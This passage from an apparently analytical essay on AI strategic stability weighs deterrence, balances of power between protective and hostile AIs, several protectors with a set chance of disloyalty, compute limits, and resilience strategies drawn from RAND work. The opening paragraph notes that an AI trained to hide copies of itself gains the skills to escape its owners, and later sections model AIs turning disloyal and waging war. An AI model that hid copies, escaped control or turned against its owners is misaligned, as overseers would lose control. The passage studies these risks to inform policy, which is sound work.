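Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct this argument at deterrence between states, not at superiority. They are unsure how much it matters, because states would train AIs to favor their own interests anyway and deterrence might buy time for better alignment research. The argument seems at least as strong against superiority, since an AI whose job is to stay ahead of all others has to keep gathering power. Minimal deterrence has a milder version of the problem. Developers would have to train an AI to hide copies of itself and keep working after an attack on its owners, and it would need the same skills to escape its owners.

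### Would a balance of power be any better?

Defenders of superiority can reply that rough equality between protective and hostile AIs might bring long wars, with people caught in the middle. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their own case for a world of many AIs depends on lasting conflict being rare. Goldstein's paper on war adds that data centers may be in cities, so an attack on an AI could kill many people. Armies also weaken as they move away from home, which helps keep human enemies apart, but nothing similar separates AIs on the same network.

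This reply is only partly convincing, because AIs have more reason to settle when war would destroy more. Suppose war between two equal AIs would destroy half of what they were fighting over. Each expects to get a quarter of the total by fighting, so settling saves the other half for them to divide. If one side instead has a 90% chance of a quick victory and war destroys only 5%, the two expect 85.5% and 9.5% from fighting, and settling saves only 5%. A small misjudgment or broken promise could outweigh that gain.

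But this calculation counts only what the AIs lose. An aggressor may not care if a city burns down around a data center, in which case the harm to people won't make it more willing to settle. That harm will make the protective AIs more willing to settle, which weakens their bargaining position. Near-equality therefore looks tolerable if an AI war would mostly destroy chips, but very bad if it would mostly kill people.

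Goldstein revives an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard that might narrow the gap. Szilard proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish "price lists" for attacks on one another's cities. For AIs, a list might match each human city with a cluster of chips that the AI would lose if it harmed the city. An AI considering an attack would then have to weigh the loss of those chips. But someone would need the ability to destroy the cluster, and the list would need revising whenever the AI grew enough to do without it.

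### Several protectors instead of one

Several protective AIs could together outweigh any aggressor without any one of them being dominant. If one became disloyal, the others could stop it, but they would need extra compute because it might join the aggressor.

The table assumes that the aggressor has 10% of the world's compute, that attack and defense take equal amounts of compute, and that each protector has an independent 10% chance of being disloyal. The protectors all have the same amount of compute.

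| Number of protectors | Disloyal protectors the rest can handle | Total compute needed | Chance that too many are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | just over 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | just over 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 12.5% or slightly more | 26% |
| 10 | 3 | just over 25% | 1.3% |

Going from one protector to five barely helps. Ten protectors with little compute to spare are much worse than one, because two disloyal ones are enough to make the defense fail. Ten that can withstand three disloyal ones are far safer, and they still need only a quarter of the world's compute.

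As with hidden copies that share one design, ten protectors with the same flaw would be little safer than one. The loyal ones would also have to agree on which of them had turned, and act before the disloyal ones did. They would need separate developers and separate owners, and probably some procedure for expelling a member that none of them could block alone. (This proposal and its arithmetic are inferences from the models described earlier.)

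### Limits on growth

Goldstein proposes slowing shifts in power by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems. If an aggressor's output stayed at 100 units, a force that could destroy 20 would still threaten a fifth of it.

A limit works only if people can check that it is being followed. Brundage thinks chips are a promising place to begin, because few companies make the best ones and large clusters are easy to see. But he notes that a country can hide who controls a cluster, that outsiders can't easily tell what the cluster is doing, and that better algorithms get more from the same chips. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, an AI with a fixed number of chips would have the equivalent of 32 times as many after five years. A hardware limit would therefore have to tighten over time or be extended to cover software research.

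Whom the limit covers also matters. If it held back only the rivals of the protective AIs, those rivals would be declining powers and might fight rather than accept it. A common limit would preserve the existing balance, so no side would be facing its last chance to strike. Enforcing it would still be hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that penalties would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations, and that few people have made concrete proposals.

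### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy aims first to avoid disaster and second to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to limit growth or win the race. It includes a resilient AI industry and defenses against AI-enabled forces, and it draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

Michael Mazarr's related RAND proposal, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes into more detail about what resilience would take. He recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening AI infrastructure, keeping spare capacity, and preparing society to function while parts of it are broken. He also recommends formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, good intelligence about its progress, and enough investment not to fall decisively behind. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful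 because each side could retaliate after an attack, and that threats of preemptive sabotage reverse this logic.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance gives anyone absolute control. His strategy suits that world because each side can see a gap opening and respond. This gradual change corresponds to the case in the bargaining example where the chance of winning falls from 60% to 55%. A drop to 20% in one year would leave much less time to disperse data centers, and promises of restraint would do little to reassure the side falling behind.

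For protective AIs, a version of this strategy would mean staying nearly as capable as the leading systems without trying to dominate them, and spreading out enough to survive an attack. That takes much more than a small hidden force, because keeping up means continuing to train new models. It also requires people to do much of the work themselves. People could install backup power at a hospital or repair a water system without knowing which AIs were loyal, and both would help whether the protective AIs were ahead or behind.
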